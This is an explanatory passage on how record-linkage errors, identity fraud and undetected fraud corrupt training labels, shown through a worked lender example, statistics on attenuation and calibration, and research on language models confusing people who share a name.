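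Fraudsters can also invent the organisations that seem to vouch for a person. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on how payment companies vet merchants, cites a 2013 US case in which the authorities charged 18 people over a $200 million credit card fraud. The FBI reported dozens of sham companies, and a Federal Reserve paper put the number at eighty. A job reference or purchase record from a sham company can look like independent evidence that a customer is real, even though the same fraudsters produced it.

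A dishonest clinic could bill an insurer for treating a patient who does not exist. The patient's record would show the treatment and no later illness. If a model is trained on the label "not readmitted within a year", every invented patient counts as a success for the treatment.

### Impostors

Impostors get into a study or service by lying about whether they qualify. They may use their real names, in which case every identifier is genuine, or sign up several times under different names. Either way, the error is in the information recorded about them.

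Suppose a lender offers cheap loans to nurses and 1,000 people take one, including 100 who are pretending to be nurses. If 3% of the real nurses and 30% of the impostors default, the lender records 57 defaults, a rate of 5.7%. A model trained on these loans would learn a false association about nurses as a group, that they are almost twice as risky as they really are, even if all the lender's links were correct.

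In a medical study, impostors can make a treatment look less effective than it is. Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 30% to 50%, but a quarter of the participants in each arm of its trial never had the illness. If 80% of these impostors report feeling well whichever treatment they receive, recovery appears to rise from 42.5% to 57.5%. The measured benefit is 15 percentage points instead of 20, and a model trained on the trial data would underestimate how much the drug helps real patients.

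### Undetected fraud among the "honest" cases

Most fraud datasets contain some fraudsters whom nobody has caught. Their label is usually "not fraud", which creates a one-sided label error, meaning that the labels are wrong in only one direction. Bourazas, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Tax Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes*, describe the error with a short equation. If p is the true probability that a case is fraudulent and η is the share of frauds that go undetected, then

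probability of the label "fraud" = (1 − η) × p.

Suppose the lender's applicants include 400 fraudsters who have never appeared on the register, in addition to the 1,000 who have. The linker still finds 900, so it misses 500 of the 1,400 and η is 36%. A link audit would show a recall of 90%, because it counts only people on the register. Ignoring the 600 false matches, a model trained on these labels would predict a 4.5% fraud risk for applicants whose true risk is 7%.

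Under the same assumptions, the chance that someone labelled "not fraud" is a hidden fraudster is ηp / (1 − (1 − η)p). This is 2.6% for an applicant with a true risk of 7% and 45% for one with a true risk of 70%, so the label is weak evidence about the most suspicious applicants.

If every fraud is equally likely to go undetected, the predicted risks all shrink by the same factor and the applicants' ranking doesn't change. A lender that only wants to investigate the riskiest 100 applicants would lose little. But some frauds are usually easier to detect than others. Suppose one group has a true fraud rate of 5%, mostly from synthetic identities, and the lender misses 90% of its frauds. Another group has a true rate of 2%, and the lender misses 20%. The labeled fraud rates would be 0.5% and 1.6%, so a model would rate the safer group as about three times as risky as the other.

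Bourazas and colleagues applied their method to 550 firms in a regulated part of the Greek energy market, all of which the tax authority had prioritised for inspection. Inspectors had confirmed violations at 37 of them. The method estimated that about five of the other firms were breaking the rules, with an 80% interval of zero to eight. Of the six firms it ranked as most suspicious, the authority had already reinspected two for its own reasons and found both noncompliant. These two results support the ranking but are too few to confirm the estimated total.

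Simulations with known answers show that the total is hard to estimate. Each simulated dataset had 45 frauds, of which 15 were hidden. The method found an average of only seven when the hidden frauds were chosen at random. It found an average of 4.5 when the least suspicious frauds were the most likely to stay hidden, and its 80% intervals for the undetected share then contained the true value just 2% of the time. The lender would have the same difficulty with well-made synthetic identities. It could get a more reliable figure by investigating a random sample of "not fraud" applicants, although a sample of 1,000 would contain only about five fraudsters.

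Delayed detection also causes one-sided errors. *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied companies listed on Chinese stock markets between 2003 and 2020. Regulators found only 30% of the known frauds in the year they happened, so a model trained on the latest year's records would be trained with most of that year's frauds labelled as honest business. Only 2.2% of the frauds took more than eight years to find, so the researchers tested their models on non-fraud labels at least eight years old. The 2.2% covers only frauds that regulators eventually discovered, so some of the old non-fraud labels may still be wrong.

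Wang and colleagues then trained a model with and without a correction for hidden fraud. They measured the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen honest case. The correction raised the AUC from 0.743 to 0.782 on the main market, and from 0.850 to 0.868 and from 0.880 to 0.882 on two smaller markets. None of these gains is large compared with the variation between the five training runs.

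A third study, *Feature-Context Consistency* (Bayram and Cordy, 2026), shows that hidden fraud in training data can badly weaken a fraud detector without an obvious warning. The detector learns only from accounts presumed honest and flags accounts that don't fit in with their neighbours. The researchers tested it on about 153,000 Ethereum cryptocurrency wallets, using simulated fraudsters who had connected themselves to the busiest honest wallets. In the main test, it caught 96.8% of them. When the researchers mixed fraudulent accounts into the training pool, up to 10% of the total, that share fell to 39.0%. False alarms stayed at or below 5%, as expected, because the researchers set the alarm threshold using the same pool. A company that monitored only false alarms would therefore miss the drop in detection.

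In the extreme case, an attacker plants false records to change what a model learns. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) reviews security experiments and concludes that a few hundred altered examples can be enough to do this, however large the dataset.

Bank data on money laundering have errors in both directions. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), which describes a detection system at one financial institution, reports that police filings can arrive late and that undetected offenders remain among the accounts treated as honest. *AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a money-laundering simulator developed with Swedish banks, adds that investigators sometimes flag an honest customer out of caution or because the customer dealt with a suspicious one. Banks seldom learn whether a case they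 reported led to a conviction, so these labels can stay wrong. The simulator can add all these errors to its data, but the published experiments, on 100,000 simulated accounts with 1,850 launderers, varied the number of available labels, not the number of wrong ones.

Errors in both directions matter for identity theft, but the equation assumes that every "fraud" label is correct. This assumption is reasonable for a firm that failed a tax inspection but not for Maria, whose label is wrong. A correction for one-sided error would be used to find more frauds among the "honest" applicants and would leave her label unchanged.

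All these measurements concern fraud labels in general. They support the conclusion that hidden fraud can distort a model, but the effect of stolen identities in particular is inferred from them. Few studies have measured how many stolen identities a training set contains or how they affect the model.

### Checks that can reveal fraud

Synthetic identities often have histories that begin abruptly. A 45-year-old with no recorded address, job or bank account before last year deserves a closer look. But a recent immigrant can have the same gap, and so can someone whose earlier records are under a previous surname. Young people also have short histories, although comparing the length of the history with the person's age clears most of them.

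Suppose 50 of the lender's 100,000 applicants are synthetic identities, and 40 of these have less than two years of history. If 3,000 genuine applicants have equally short histories, the check flags 3,040 people, and only 1.3% of them are invented. It also misses the ten synthetic identities with longer histories, and most identity thefts, because the victim's history is real. Bayram and Cordy's results suggest the same problem with newcomers, because their detector flagged accounts with honest characteristics but no genuine connections as reliably as it flagged fraudulent ones. Records from an immigrant's previous country may show whether the identity is real, so the lender should ask for them before it changes a label.

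Another sign is a phone number, address or bank account that many supposed people share. Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, used shared addresses, postcodes and payment partners to look for money mules, customers whose accounts receive and pass on criminal funds. Their data covered 94,063 accounts at Indian banks, of which investigators had confirmed 2.6% as mules. The model found nine in ten of the mules held back for testing, and 83% of the accounts it flagged were confirmed mules. Some of the others may have been mules that the banks had missed. The model also used the timing and size of payments, so these figures do not measure how well shared details work alone.

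Connections can be useful because they are harder to fake than a person's own answers. In the Greek tax study, two of the six most suspicious firms had fairly ordinary figures and stood out only because of their links to other firms. Neither had yet received a follow-up inspection. The researchers warn that a connection to a violator is not evidence of taking part in the violation. Likewise, families, students in a hall of residence and immigrants who share a house have details in common for innocent reasons. If the lender turns such flags into "fraud" labels, its next model will learn that sharing an address is a sign of fraud. The check also misses a thief who works alone or uses a different phone number for each identity.

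Searching for impossible combinations of events can expose false matches, and it can also reveal two people using one identity. If a patient is in a hospital bed in Glasgow while someone with the same name and insurance number has a scan in London, one of the records probably belongs to somebody else. Medical records from different years can also conflict, as when a 2024 scan shows a gallbladder that a surgeon removed in 2020. These conflicts do not show whether the cause is theft or an ordinary false match. The search also misses a thief who lives near the victim, or a synthetic identity that only one fraudster uses. It can wrongly flag people who share a bank card with a partner, attend appointments by phone or have a record dated when a clerk typed it in.

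A confirmed report from a victim is usually the best evidence of identity theft, and it may show when the theft began, so the lender can keep the victim's earlier records. But a synthetic identity may produce no report at all, and victims can report only the theft they know about. Fromer describes victims who found out from a demand for payment, an error on a credit report or a refusal of insurance, and cites US figures in which 13% of victims reported misuse lasting six months or more.

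The lender also needs to confirm reports before it relabels anyone, because a borrower may claim identity theft to escape a genuine debt. Even an honest complaint may be in the wrong category. *Semi-Automated Detection of Gaps in LLM Security Knowledge* (2026) used 981 complaints to a US consumer finance regulator, drawn largely from categories likely to contain identity theft. The researchers read them and found that only 427 (43.5%) described identity theft. The sample included complaints about other kinds of fraud and about products such as credit cards, so the figure does not mean that most people who report identity theft are mistaken. But a lender should still read the complaint and check the evidence rather than take the label from the category the customer selected.

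## What a predictive model learns from wrong links

The lender now trains a model on the labels it has, including the wrong ones. False matches scattered at random mostly weaken real associations, but if they are concentrated in one group, they can create an association that does not exist. More data then increases the model's confidence in it.

### How random false matches weaken an association

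The effect is easiest to see in linear regression, which fits a straight line through the data. Suppose the lender wants to predict customers' monthly spending, Y, from their monthly income, X, and has to link two files to bring the figures together. With correct links, each extra £100 of income goes with an extra £20 of spending. The slope of the line is

β = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X).

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how much income and spending vary together, and the variance, Var(X), measures how widely incomes are spread.

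Suppose that a share λ of the links are false, and that each false link pairs a customer's income with the spending of a stranger chosen at random. Among the correct links, the covariance is still Cov(X, Y). Among the false ones it is zero, because a random stranger's spending has nothing to do with the customer's income. As long as customers with false links have the same average income as the rest, the covariance over the whole file is the weighted average of the two:

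(1 − λ) · Cov(X, Y) + λ · 0.

The customers' own incomes have not changed, so Var(X) stays the same and the slope becomes (1 − λ)β. Since 1 − λ is the precision of the links, a precision of 60% would reduce the £20 to £12.

Statisticians call this attenuation. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (Briscolini, Di Consiglio and colleagues, 2017) credits John Neter and his co-authors with first showing, in the 1960s, how linkage errors affect linear regression. An attenuated model pulls every prediction towards the average. A customer who earns £1,000 more than average spends £200 more, but the model predicts only £120 more. For customers with below-average incomes, the model predicts too much spending.

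Real linkers do not choose strangers at random. Robach, van de Wiel and Hof (2026), in *FlexRL*, point out that the details used for linking, such as birth year and postcode, are often related to the things an analyst wants to study. A false match usually joins two people of similar age from similar places, who may also have similar incomes and spending. If the slope among the false links is β_F instead of zero, the overall slope is

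(1 − λ)β + λβ_F.

If the slope among the false links were £10 and λ were 40%, the model would learn a slope of £16. A developer who assumed random errors would expect £12 and overestimate the damage. Estimating λ also requires an audit of the links. In an Italian household survey that Robach and colleagues linked, the false-link rate estimated from the linker's own scores was 2%, but the true rate was 16%.

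### Attenuation in real linked data

Researchers in rural Tanzania had a rare chance to compare results from correct and incorrect links. *Impact of linkage quality on inferences drawn from analyses* (Rentsch, Harron and colleagues, 2018) covers 405 people newly diagnosed with HIV, either at a clinic or in a village survey. Fieldworkers had established the true links, largely by talking to patients and checking details such as who lived in their household. The outcome was how quickly people registered for HIV care. With the true links, the hazard ratio was 4.98, meaning that at any given time people diagnosed at a clinic were registering at about five times the rate of those diagnosed in the survey.

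The researchers then linked the same people automatically at four thresholds. The table compares their results with a rough prediction from the attenuation formula, made by multiplying the logarithm of the true hazard ratio by the precision of the links.

| Threshold | Links | Precision | Predicted hazard ratio | Measured hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 405 | 61% | 2.7 | 2.8 (1.7 to 4.4) |
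| Low | 359 | 65% | 2.8 | 3.3 (2.0 to 5.5) |
| Medium | 235 | 74% | 3.3 | 2.4 (1.0 to 5.9) |
| High | 106 | 90% | 4.2 | 1.7 (0.2 to 16.9) |

At the minimum threshold, 39% of the links were false and the formula was almost exactly right. That may be partly luck, because the formula assumes that errors are random, and these were not. People with false matches were more likely to have been diagnosed at a clinic, and their linked records were less likely to show registration for care.

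Stricter thresholds should have brought the estimate closer to five, but it fell at the two strictest. The intervals there are so wide that chance could explain the fall. Rentsch and colleagues also suspect selection, because the chance of a link depended on both where people were diagnosed and whether they registered. They concluded that no threshold gave an unbiased result. The errors also lowered the share of people recorded as registering for care, from 29% in the true data to between 17% and 19% in the automatically linked data, so a model trained on those links would underestimate registration overall.

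Other studies mostly found effects in the same direction. *The Impact of Data Linkage Errors on Health and Social Research* (Monchka, Gedara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications, 11 of which reported that linkage errors considerably affected their findings. False matches reduced the size of estimated effects, while missed matches made estimates less precise and excluded some groups more than others. Researchers are more likely to write about linkage error when they find that it matters, so the review does not show that 85% of linked studies are wrong. All 13 publications concern statistical analyses in health and social science, not trained models used for decisions about individuals.

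### Missed matches change who is in the data

Raising the match threshold removes false matches, but it can leave an unrepresentative set of people. *Causal Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in an estimated treatment effect into attenuation bias and sampling bias. Attenuation bias comes from false matches and, under the paper's assumptions, multiplies the effect by one minus the expected share of false links, as in linear regression. Sampling bias arises when the people the linker finds differ from the population of interest.

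They demonstrate both with data from a US study of women's health, in which 1,194 women appeared in both files. With the true links, taking up physical activity lowered a hormone called DHA-S by about 18 units. At a moderately strict threshold, about 10% of the links were false, and the better estimates were close to that figure. At a very strict threshold, the activity seemed to raise the hormone by about 15 units. The linker was most confident about women with distinctive details, so the very strict threshold left too few other women in the data. False matches cannot explain the reversal, because a 10% share of them would only change the estimate from −18 to about −16.

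Missed matches can also exclude disadvantaged people. *Biases arising from linked administrative data for epidemiological research* (Shaw, Harron and colleagues, 2022) describes a database of 131 million Brazilians whose families had applied for social assistance. Almost every child in it should have a birth record, so a child without a link is either a missed match or an unregistered birth. The share of birth records linked rose from 39.4% to 80.2% between 2001 and 2015. Linked people were more likely to be White, to be better educated, to live in towns and to have better housing. A model of child health trained only on the linked records would have learned least about the poorest families.

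Missed matches also distort comparisons between groups when the unlinked people stay in the training data with a negative label. Shaw and colleagues note that people receiving benefits have their records updated every two years, while the records of former recipients may become out of date. Suppose 2% of each group die, and the linker finds 90% of the deaths among current recipients but only 60% among former ones. The labelled death rates would be 1.8% and 1.2%, so a model trained on them would predict a 50% higher risk of death for current recipients. The researchers suggest that linking everybody using their original records may sometimes be better, because the errors would be more evenly distributed, although there would be more of them.

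### How uneven errors create an association

The lender's labels contain the same problem in reverse, because its uneven errors are false matches. An applicant can receive the label "fraud" in two ways. Either the applicant is on the register and the linker finds the entry, or the applicant is not on it and the linker makes a false match. Among applicants with characteristics x, the share labelled "fraud" is therefore

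q(x) = r · p(x) + f(x) · (1 − p(x)).

Here q(x) is the observed rate, p(x) is the true rate and r is the recall. The false-match rate, f(x), is the share of people not on the register whom the linker wrongly links. The earlier equation for undetected fraud is the special case in which f(x) is zero. Even a well-designed model trained to predict the labels will approach q(x), because that is the rate in its data.

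If the lender's 600 false matches were spread evenly over the 99,000 applicants not on the register, f would be 0.6% for everyone. Applicants with a true risk of 1% would have an observed rate of 1.5%, and those with a true risk of 10% would have an observed rate of 9.5%. The model would still rank them correctly, but the second group would seem about six times as risky as the first instead of ten times. Although 40% of the links are false, the difference between the two rates would shrink by only about a tenth. The (1 − λ) rule does not apply here because most of the lender's labels come from the absence of a link.

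In fact, half of the false matches involve the 5,000 applicants with common surnames.

| Group | True rate, p | Recall, r | False-match rate, f | Observed rate, q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common surnames | 1% | 90% | 6.06% | 6.9% |
| Everyone else | 1% | 90% | 0.32% | 1.2% |

For the common-surname group, the equation gives 0.9% from correct links and 6.0% from false ones. A model that fits the labels perfectly learns that these applicants are 5.7 times as likely as others to be fraudsters, although the true rates are identical. It would give an ordinary applicant with a common surname the same score as an applicant outside the group whose true risk was 7.3%.

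The model also harms people without false labels. Suppose the surname group is its only input and the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 5%. The linker put false labels on 300 people in the group, but the lender would refuse all 4,950 who are not on the register, as well as every future applicant with a common surname.

Removing surnames from the inputs may not solve the problem, because other inputs can reveal the same information. In a postcode where half of the applicants have common surnames, the observed fraud rate would be about 4.1%. A model that used postcodes would learn that rate and apply it to everyone there, including people with rare surnames. If no input were related to the surname group, the model would predict the same 1.5% for both groups, which is too high.

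A model can also assign a very high probability to a false association. Suppose the model can use full names and birth years, and 100 applicants each share both with someone on the register. Only ten of them are the people listed, but the linker can't distinguish them from the others and links 90% of each group. The model would then learn a 90% fraud risk for applicants whose true risk is 10%.

In this case the labels contain no information about who is really on the register. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the rates of the two kinds of error to add up to less than 1 for every combination of inputs, which means that f(x) must be lower than the recall. These labels break that condition. The lender's labels still satisfy it on average, and also within the common-surname group as a whole, so an average over a large group can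 hide a smaller one in which the labels are useless.

### Why more data and calibration do not help

Collecting more data reduces random variation, but it does not change q(x). With 500 applicants in the common-surname group, a 95% interval around the observed rate would be about 4.7–9.1%. It would narrow to about 6.2–7.6% with 5,000 applicants and 6.7–7.1% with 50,000. The true rate of 1% is outside all three intervals.

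Larger files can increase the number of false matches. Robach and colleagues explain that as files grow, each record has more possible partners, but identifiers such as birth year do not become more distinctive. When their own linker compared people within the same Italian region, 31% of its links were false. When it compared people across the whole country, 57% were false. For two other linkers, about 70% of links were false in both comparisons.

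If the lender checks its model's calibration on 5,000 new applicants with common surnames, the same linker will label about 345 of them "fraud". That matches the 6.9% the model predicted, so the model passes the check.

The check would also penalise a model that correctly predicted 1% for everybody, because that model would seem to underestimate fraud in the common-surname group by 5.9 percentage points. Recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's probabilities to fit a set of labels, would then replace the correct figure with the false one. Averages can also make the problem look minor. The lender's original model differs from the true fraud rate by an average of only 0.5 percentage points, because 95% of applicants are in the group with the small error.

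*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) uses the same equation with constant error rates. It shows that neither more test cases nor a majority vote among several error-prone labellers will generally remove the bias. In one experiment, Hanada and Futami trained models on the original labels of four datasets, then recalibrated them on labels with simulated errors. Recalibration increased the average gap between predicted and true rates in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and method. The gap rose from 8.4 percentage points to between 9.1 and 12.5 for credit default data, and from 6.4 to between 11.4 and 15.3 for mortgage data.

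Another of their experiments used real human mistakes. Three people had labelled each photograph in a set, and the researchers used these answers to recalibrate a model that separated animals from vehicles. The calibration error fell from 2.8 points to less than half a point when measured against the same answers, but it rose when measured against the dataset's original labels. A developer who had only the human answers would have recorded a large improvement.

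Recalibrating on faulty labels can still reduce a model's calibration error. In *LWCal*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) corrupted both the training labels and the recalibration labels in nine small datasets, then tested the models on correct labels. A standard recalibration method reduced the average calibration error from 18.8 points to 14.7 with faulty labels, and to 5.7 with correct ones. Errors in the training labels had given these models poor probabilities to begin with, so even recalibrating on faulty labels could improve them. The researchers also corrupted the two sets of labels independently, whereas the lender's linker makes the same kind of mistake about the same kind of person in both.

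### Can a large model average the errors out?

Many developers expect a model trained on enough examples to average out the errors in its labels. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (Peng and Jin, 2025) recounts early evidence for and against this: deep networks proved surprisingly resilient to large numbers of wrong labels, but other work showed that they could memorise random data. These findings are compatible because a network can store the wrong label of an example it has seen and still follow the general pattern when given a new one.

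Peng and Jin's experiments support the case for averaging when errors are random. They trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and its accuracy on new images was 73.8%. When they replaced half of the labels with random wrong ones, accuracy fell to 71.1%. It rose to 74.8% when they also doubled the amount of training, so that the model saw as many correct labels as before. Accuracy fell more on smaller datasets, for example from 64.5% to 45.9% on a subset with 100 categories.

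Averaging works here because the classifier only has to choose the most likely category. Suppose there are ten categories and half of the labels are wrong at random. The correct category still has 50% of the labels, while each of the others has less than 6%, so the classifier can easily pick the correct one. But a model that fits these labels will give the correct category a probability of only 50%, when it should be close to 100%.

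Peng and Jin's test of a small language model, GPT-2, seems to show the same thing. They replaced half of the words it had to predict with random ones, and its loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct word. If a model learned the right probabilities but halved them because half of its training answers were random, its loss would be about 0.69 higher. The measured increase was 0.72, so the random words did little damage to what the model learned about language, but it had also learned to expect random words, as the label equation predicts.

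Consistent errors are more dangerous than random ones. Peng and Jin compared the two on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. In the consistent case, every mislabeled picture in a category got the same wrong label. With a third of the labels wrong in this way, accuracy was still 88%, because correct labels outnumbered false ones two to one. Accuracy collapsed only when half were wrong and the two labels were equally common. It was then 41%, compared with 85% when half the labels were wrong at random.

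This tolerance would not help the lender, because it needs probabilities for a rare event. A model that called every applicant "not fraud" would be right 99% of the time in both surname groups, and the false matches would not change that. The linkage errors do harm by raising the common-surname group's apparent fraud rate from 1% to 6.9%, which accuracy does not measure. The errors would cancel out in a group's fraud rate only if it had as many missed matches as false ones, but the common-surname group has five missed matches and 300 false ones.

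Linkage errors should therefore average out when they are unrelated to anything the model can observe and the user needs only the most likely answer or a ranking. Random errors can still distort the model's probabilities. If the error rate depends on an input, or on something an input reveals, a larger model may do more harm because it is better at finding the pattern.

Models that generate examples have less protection from wrong labels than models that choose the most likely category. Peng and Jin trained an image generator on CIFAR-10 with half of the labels randomly wrong. The share of its pictures that matched the requested category fell from 94% to 41%, while a standard measure of image quality stayed fairly stable. The generator reproduced the mixture in its training data. By the same reasoning, a generator trained on two people's pictures merged under one name could produce convincing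 pictures of either person when given that name, although this experiment did not involve people.

Memorisation creates a further risk for people with false labels. Suppose the lender's model is large enough to memorise individual cases, and one of the 600 falsely matched applicants reapplies with nearly the same details. The model may give that person a fraud risk close to 100%, even if it gives sensible scores to similar new applicants. A test on new applicants would not reveal this. To find such cases, the lender would have to score the people in its training data and check the links behind the highest predictions.

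## What a language model learns about people who share a name

An auditor can sample the list of links that a linker produces. A language model's training text has no such list, because it contains people's names without identifiers. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) attributes the confusion of people and things that share a name to this lack of stable identifiers. If two people are called Daniel Marsh, only the surrounding words show which of them a sentence is about.

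### How true sentences combine into a false one

Suppose one Daniel Marsh is a convicted arsonist from Leeds and another teaches chemistry in Bristol. The training text contains 200 sentences about the arsonist and ten about the teacher, all of them true. A model that learns to predict the next word of this text has no separate entry for each man, so its predictions after the name approach a mixture:

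P(next word | name, context) = Σ P(person | name, context) × P(next word | person, context).

The sum runs over everyone with that name. Given the name alone, the odds are 20 to 1 that the sentence concerns the arsonist.

Context changes these odds much as an agreeing field does in record linkage. Suppose the word "teacher" appears in five of the ten sentences about the teacher and in two of the 200 about the arsonist, perhaps because a reporter mentioned his wife's job. The word is 50 times as common in sentences about the teacher, so it moves the odds from 20 to 1 against the teacher to 2.5 to 1 in his favour. As linkage weights, the name contributes −4.3 and the word +5.6. Even if a model had learned these frequencies perfectly, there would still be a 29% chance that a sentence containing both "Daniel Marsh" and "teacher" was about the arsonist.

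Two men might be named Daniel Marsh, one a chemistry teacher in Bristol and the other a convicted arsonist. A chatbot builds its answer a word or so at a time. It might start with "Daniel Marsh teaches chemistry in Bristol" and continue with "and served four years for arson". Each half comes from true sentences, but the full sentence is false of both men. Removing every false statement from the training text would therefore not prevent the error. If a school asked about the teacher, the chatbot might instead describe only the arsonist. The school would be just as badly misled, even though every sentence was true of the arsonist.

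Names carry some information about the people who have them. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026) used this information to predict nationality. Two prompts each asked a language model for up to four famous people with the same or a similar name, and the method predicted the nationality that came up most often. It was right 81.7% of the time across 99 nationalities. The method works because people with similar names often come from the same country. They don't tend to share a criminal record, but ordinary training text doesn't mark which facts namesakes are likely to have in common.

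### Knowledge overshadowing

In the example, the model gave the word "teacher" exactly as much weight as the text justified. Real models can give such words too little weight. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when two sets of facts share most of their words and one set appears much more often in the training data. It divides each statement into three parts, shown here for the two men.

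| Part | More frequent fact (a) | Rarer fact (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words, X | Daniel Marsh of … is | Daniel Marsh of … is |
| Distinguishing words, x | Leeds | Bristol |
| Answer, Y | an arsonist | a teacher |

Overshadowing occurs when the prompt contains the rarer distinguishing word, "Bristol", but the model still produces the more frequent answer, "an arsonist". The model behaves as if the prompt contained only the shared words.

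Zhang and colleagues measure this with two probabilities. The recall rate, RR, is the probability that the model gives answer a when the prompt contains the distinguishing words for a. The hallucination rate, HR, is the probability that it gives answer a when the prompt contains those for b. The relative hallucination rate is

R = HR / RR.

If a model's answers described the Leeds man as an arsonist 90% of the time and the Bristol man as an arsonist 36% of the time, R would be 36% divided by 90%, or 0.4. Dividing by the rate for the Leeds man accounts for how well the model learned the frequent fact, his conviction, since a model that had barely learned it would seldom attach it to anyone.

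To control what the models had seen, the researchers trained them from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens, the words and parts of words that language models process. They changed one of three quantities at a time:

- popularity, P, the number of examples of the frequent fact divided by the number of examples of the rarer one, from 2 to 100;
- length, L, the number of shared and distinguishing tokens together divided by the number of distinguishing tokens, from 1 to 100;
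- model size, S, from 160 million to 13 billion adjustable numbers, using the designs of the Pythia, Phi, GPT-J, Mistral and Llama models.

R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity. For popularity, the formula is

R(P) = α log(P / P_c),

where α and P_c are constants fitted to the results. The formulas for length and size have the same form, with their own constants.

Under this formula, every tenfold increase in popularity adds the same amount to R. If R were 0.2 when the arsonist had ten times as many mentions as the teacher and 0.4 when he had 100 times as many, it would be 0.6 at 1,000 times. The first few dozen articles about a crime could therefore do as much harm to a namesake as the next few hundred. HR can't exceed 100%, so the formula must fail at some ratio beyond those the researchers tested.

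The length result suggests that a model can easily miss a single distinguishing word in a long question. With ten shared tokens and one distinguishing token, L is 11. Three more distinguishing tokens would lower L to 3.5, so a question that gave the teacher's school and subject as well as his city should be safer.

Larger models had higher relative hallucination rates. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data more efficiently and absorb rare facts into common ones in the process. But the largest model had only 13 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for the models behind today's chatbots. For larger models, the researchers give only individual examples. When asked who wrote a particular paper, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion adjustable numbers, named the person who wrote a better-known paper with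 a similar title. When asked about a famous African researcher in machine learning, a Qwen model named Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. These chosen examples show that the error occurs in larger models, but not how often.

With constants fitted on the artificial data, the formulas also predicted the hallucination rates of models that the researchers later trained on ordinary-language tasks about places, times and other invented facts, with an average relative error of 8%. None of the main experiments involved people with the same name. The same effect is likely for namesakes because they have the structure that the formulas describe, a long shared part and a short distinguishing one, but this is an inference.

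Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy called CoDA, which changes how a finished model chooses its words and needs no retraining. It hides parts of the question in turn and compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without them. If hiding "Bristol" barely changes the probabilities, the model has been ignoring that word. CoDA then scores each candidate word y by

log p(y | full question) − log p(y | question with the word hidden).

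Suppose a model gives "arsonist" a probability of 60% and "teacher" 30% with the full question, but 80% and 5% when "Bristol" is hidden. Ordinary decoding would choose "arsonist". CoDA favours "teacher", because including "Bristol" makes that word six times as likely and makes "arsonist" less likely.

On the researchers' own test of overshadowed facts about time, CoDA raised the share of correct answers from 41.4% to 65.0% for Llama-2-7B-chat and from 39.5% to 61.2% for Mistral-7B. On artificial facts, the share rose from about 21% to 46.8% and 49.5%, so both models still got more than half wrong. CoDA also depends on the question containing a distinguishing word and on the model having learned something about the less famous person, so it can't help if the teacher never appeared in the training text.

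### Separating namesakes in a model's knowledge

A large model can often give different facts about two things with the same name if the question specifies which one. Hu and colleagues relied on this to build a knowledge base entirely from the output of language models. They asked GPT-5.1 for facts about one starting subject, then about everything named in its answers, and so on. The resulting knowledge base contained 38.4 million short statements, such as "Europe has the major city Munich", about 1.6 million people, places and other things.

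Each entry in the knowledge base has its own identifier and a short description. When a new statement mentions a name, the program finds up to five entries with similar names. GPT-5-mini, a cheaper model, compares the statement with their descriptions to determine whether any of them matches. Suppose GPT-5.1 generates the statement that *Munich* is a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, but the knowledge base contains only the German city. GPT-5-mini should find no match, and the program then creates a new entry for the 2005 film. The program includes the description in later requests to GPT-5.1, so it requests facts about "Munich, a 2005 film" instead of just "Munich".

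When many entries share a name, a second comparison matches entries with exactly that name by their descriptions. In a smaller version without this step, five of 100 mentions that should have received new entries were added to existing ones.

In the knowledge base, 131,990 entries share 41,275 names, so treating each name as one thing would have confused them. In samples of the finished version that the researchers checked by hand, the program was right in 98 of 100 cases where it merged mentions with the same name, and in all 100 where it kept same-named entries apart. With so small a sample, the true rate of false merges could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%. Many of the entries are also easier to tell apart than people who share a name. They include 309 faculties of law and 113 airport terminals called "Terminal 1", which a description can distinguish by naming the university or airport.

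Merging different names for the same thing was less reliable, with 91 of 100 merges correct. A missed merge is equivalent to a split identity. The eurozone has 21 member countries, but a version of the knowledge base that relied on names alone listed 365 members. The full version listed 30, and the researchers attribute most of the remaining excess to separate entries for countries and their governments.

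These results suggest that training does not always leave a model unable to tell namesakes apart, and that a good description can help it identify the right one. But the manual checks tested only whether the program put each mention under the right entry, not whether GPT-5.1 mixed facts about one namesake into its statements about another. A general check of 200 statements found that 94.5% were true and 2% were false, but no separate figures were reported for shared names. GPT-5.1 also wrote the descriptions itself, so if it had already confused two people, its descriptions of them could be false from the start.

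### When a text does not give the answer

Researchers and companies now use language models to label text, including text that will train other models. If a text about an ordinary person leaves out a detail, the model may supply one it learned about a famous namesake. *When the Text Is Silent* (Wang and Song, 2026) calls this a memory shortcut and tests three current commercial models for it.

The researchers chose 995 public figures from the most-viewed people on English Wikipedia. For each one, they wrote short texts about an ordinary person with the same name. Some texts contradicted the famous person's details, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. Others gave no relevant details and might mention only that the person had joined a community choir. The models had to label the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender using only the text, and to answer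 "cannot determine" if the text did not include that information.

The same texts also appeared with up to four control names per famous person. One control kept the person's first name, another kept the surname, a near miss differed from the full name by a single edit, and a made-up name matched only the person's region and gender. Any difference between the famous name and its controls must come from what the model had learned about that name.

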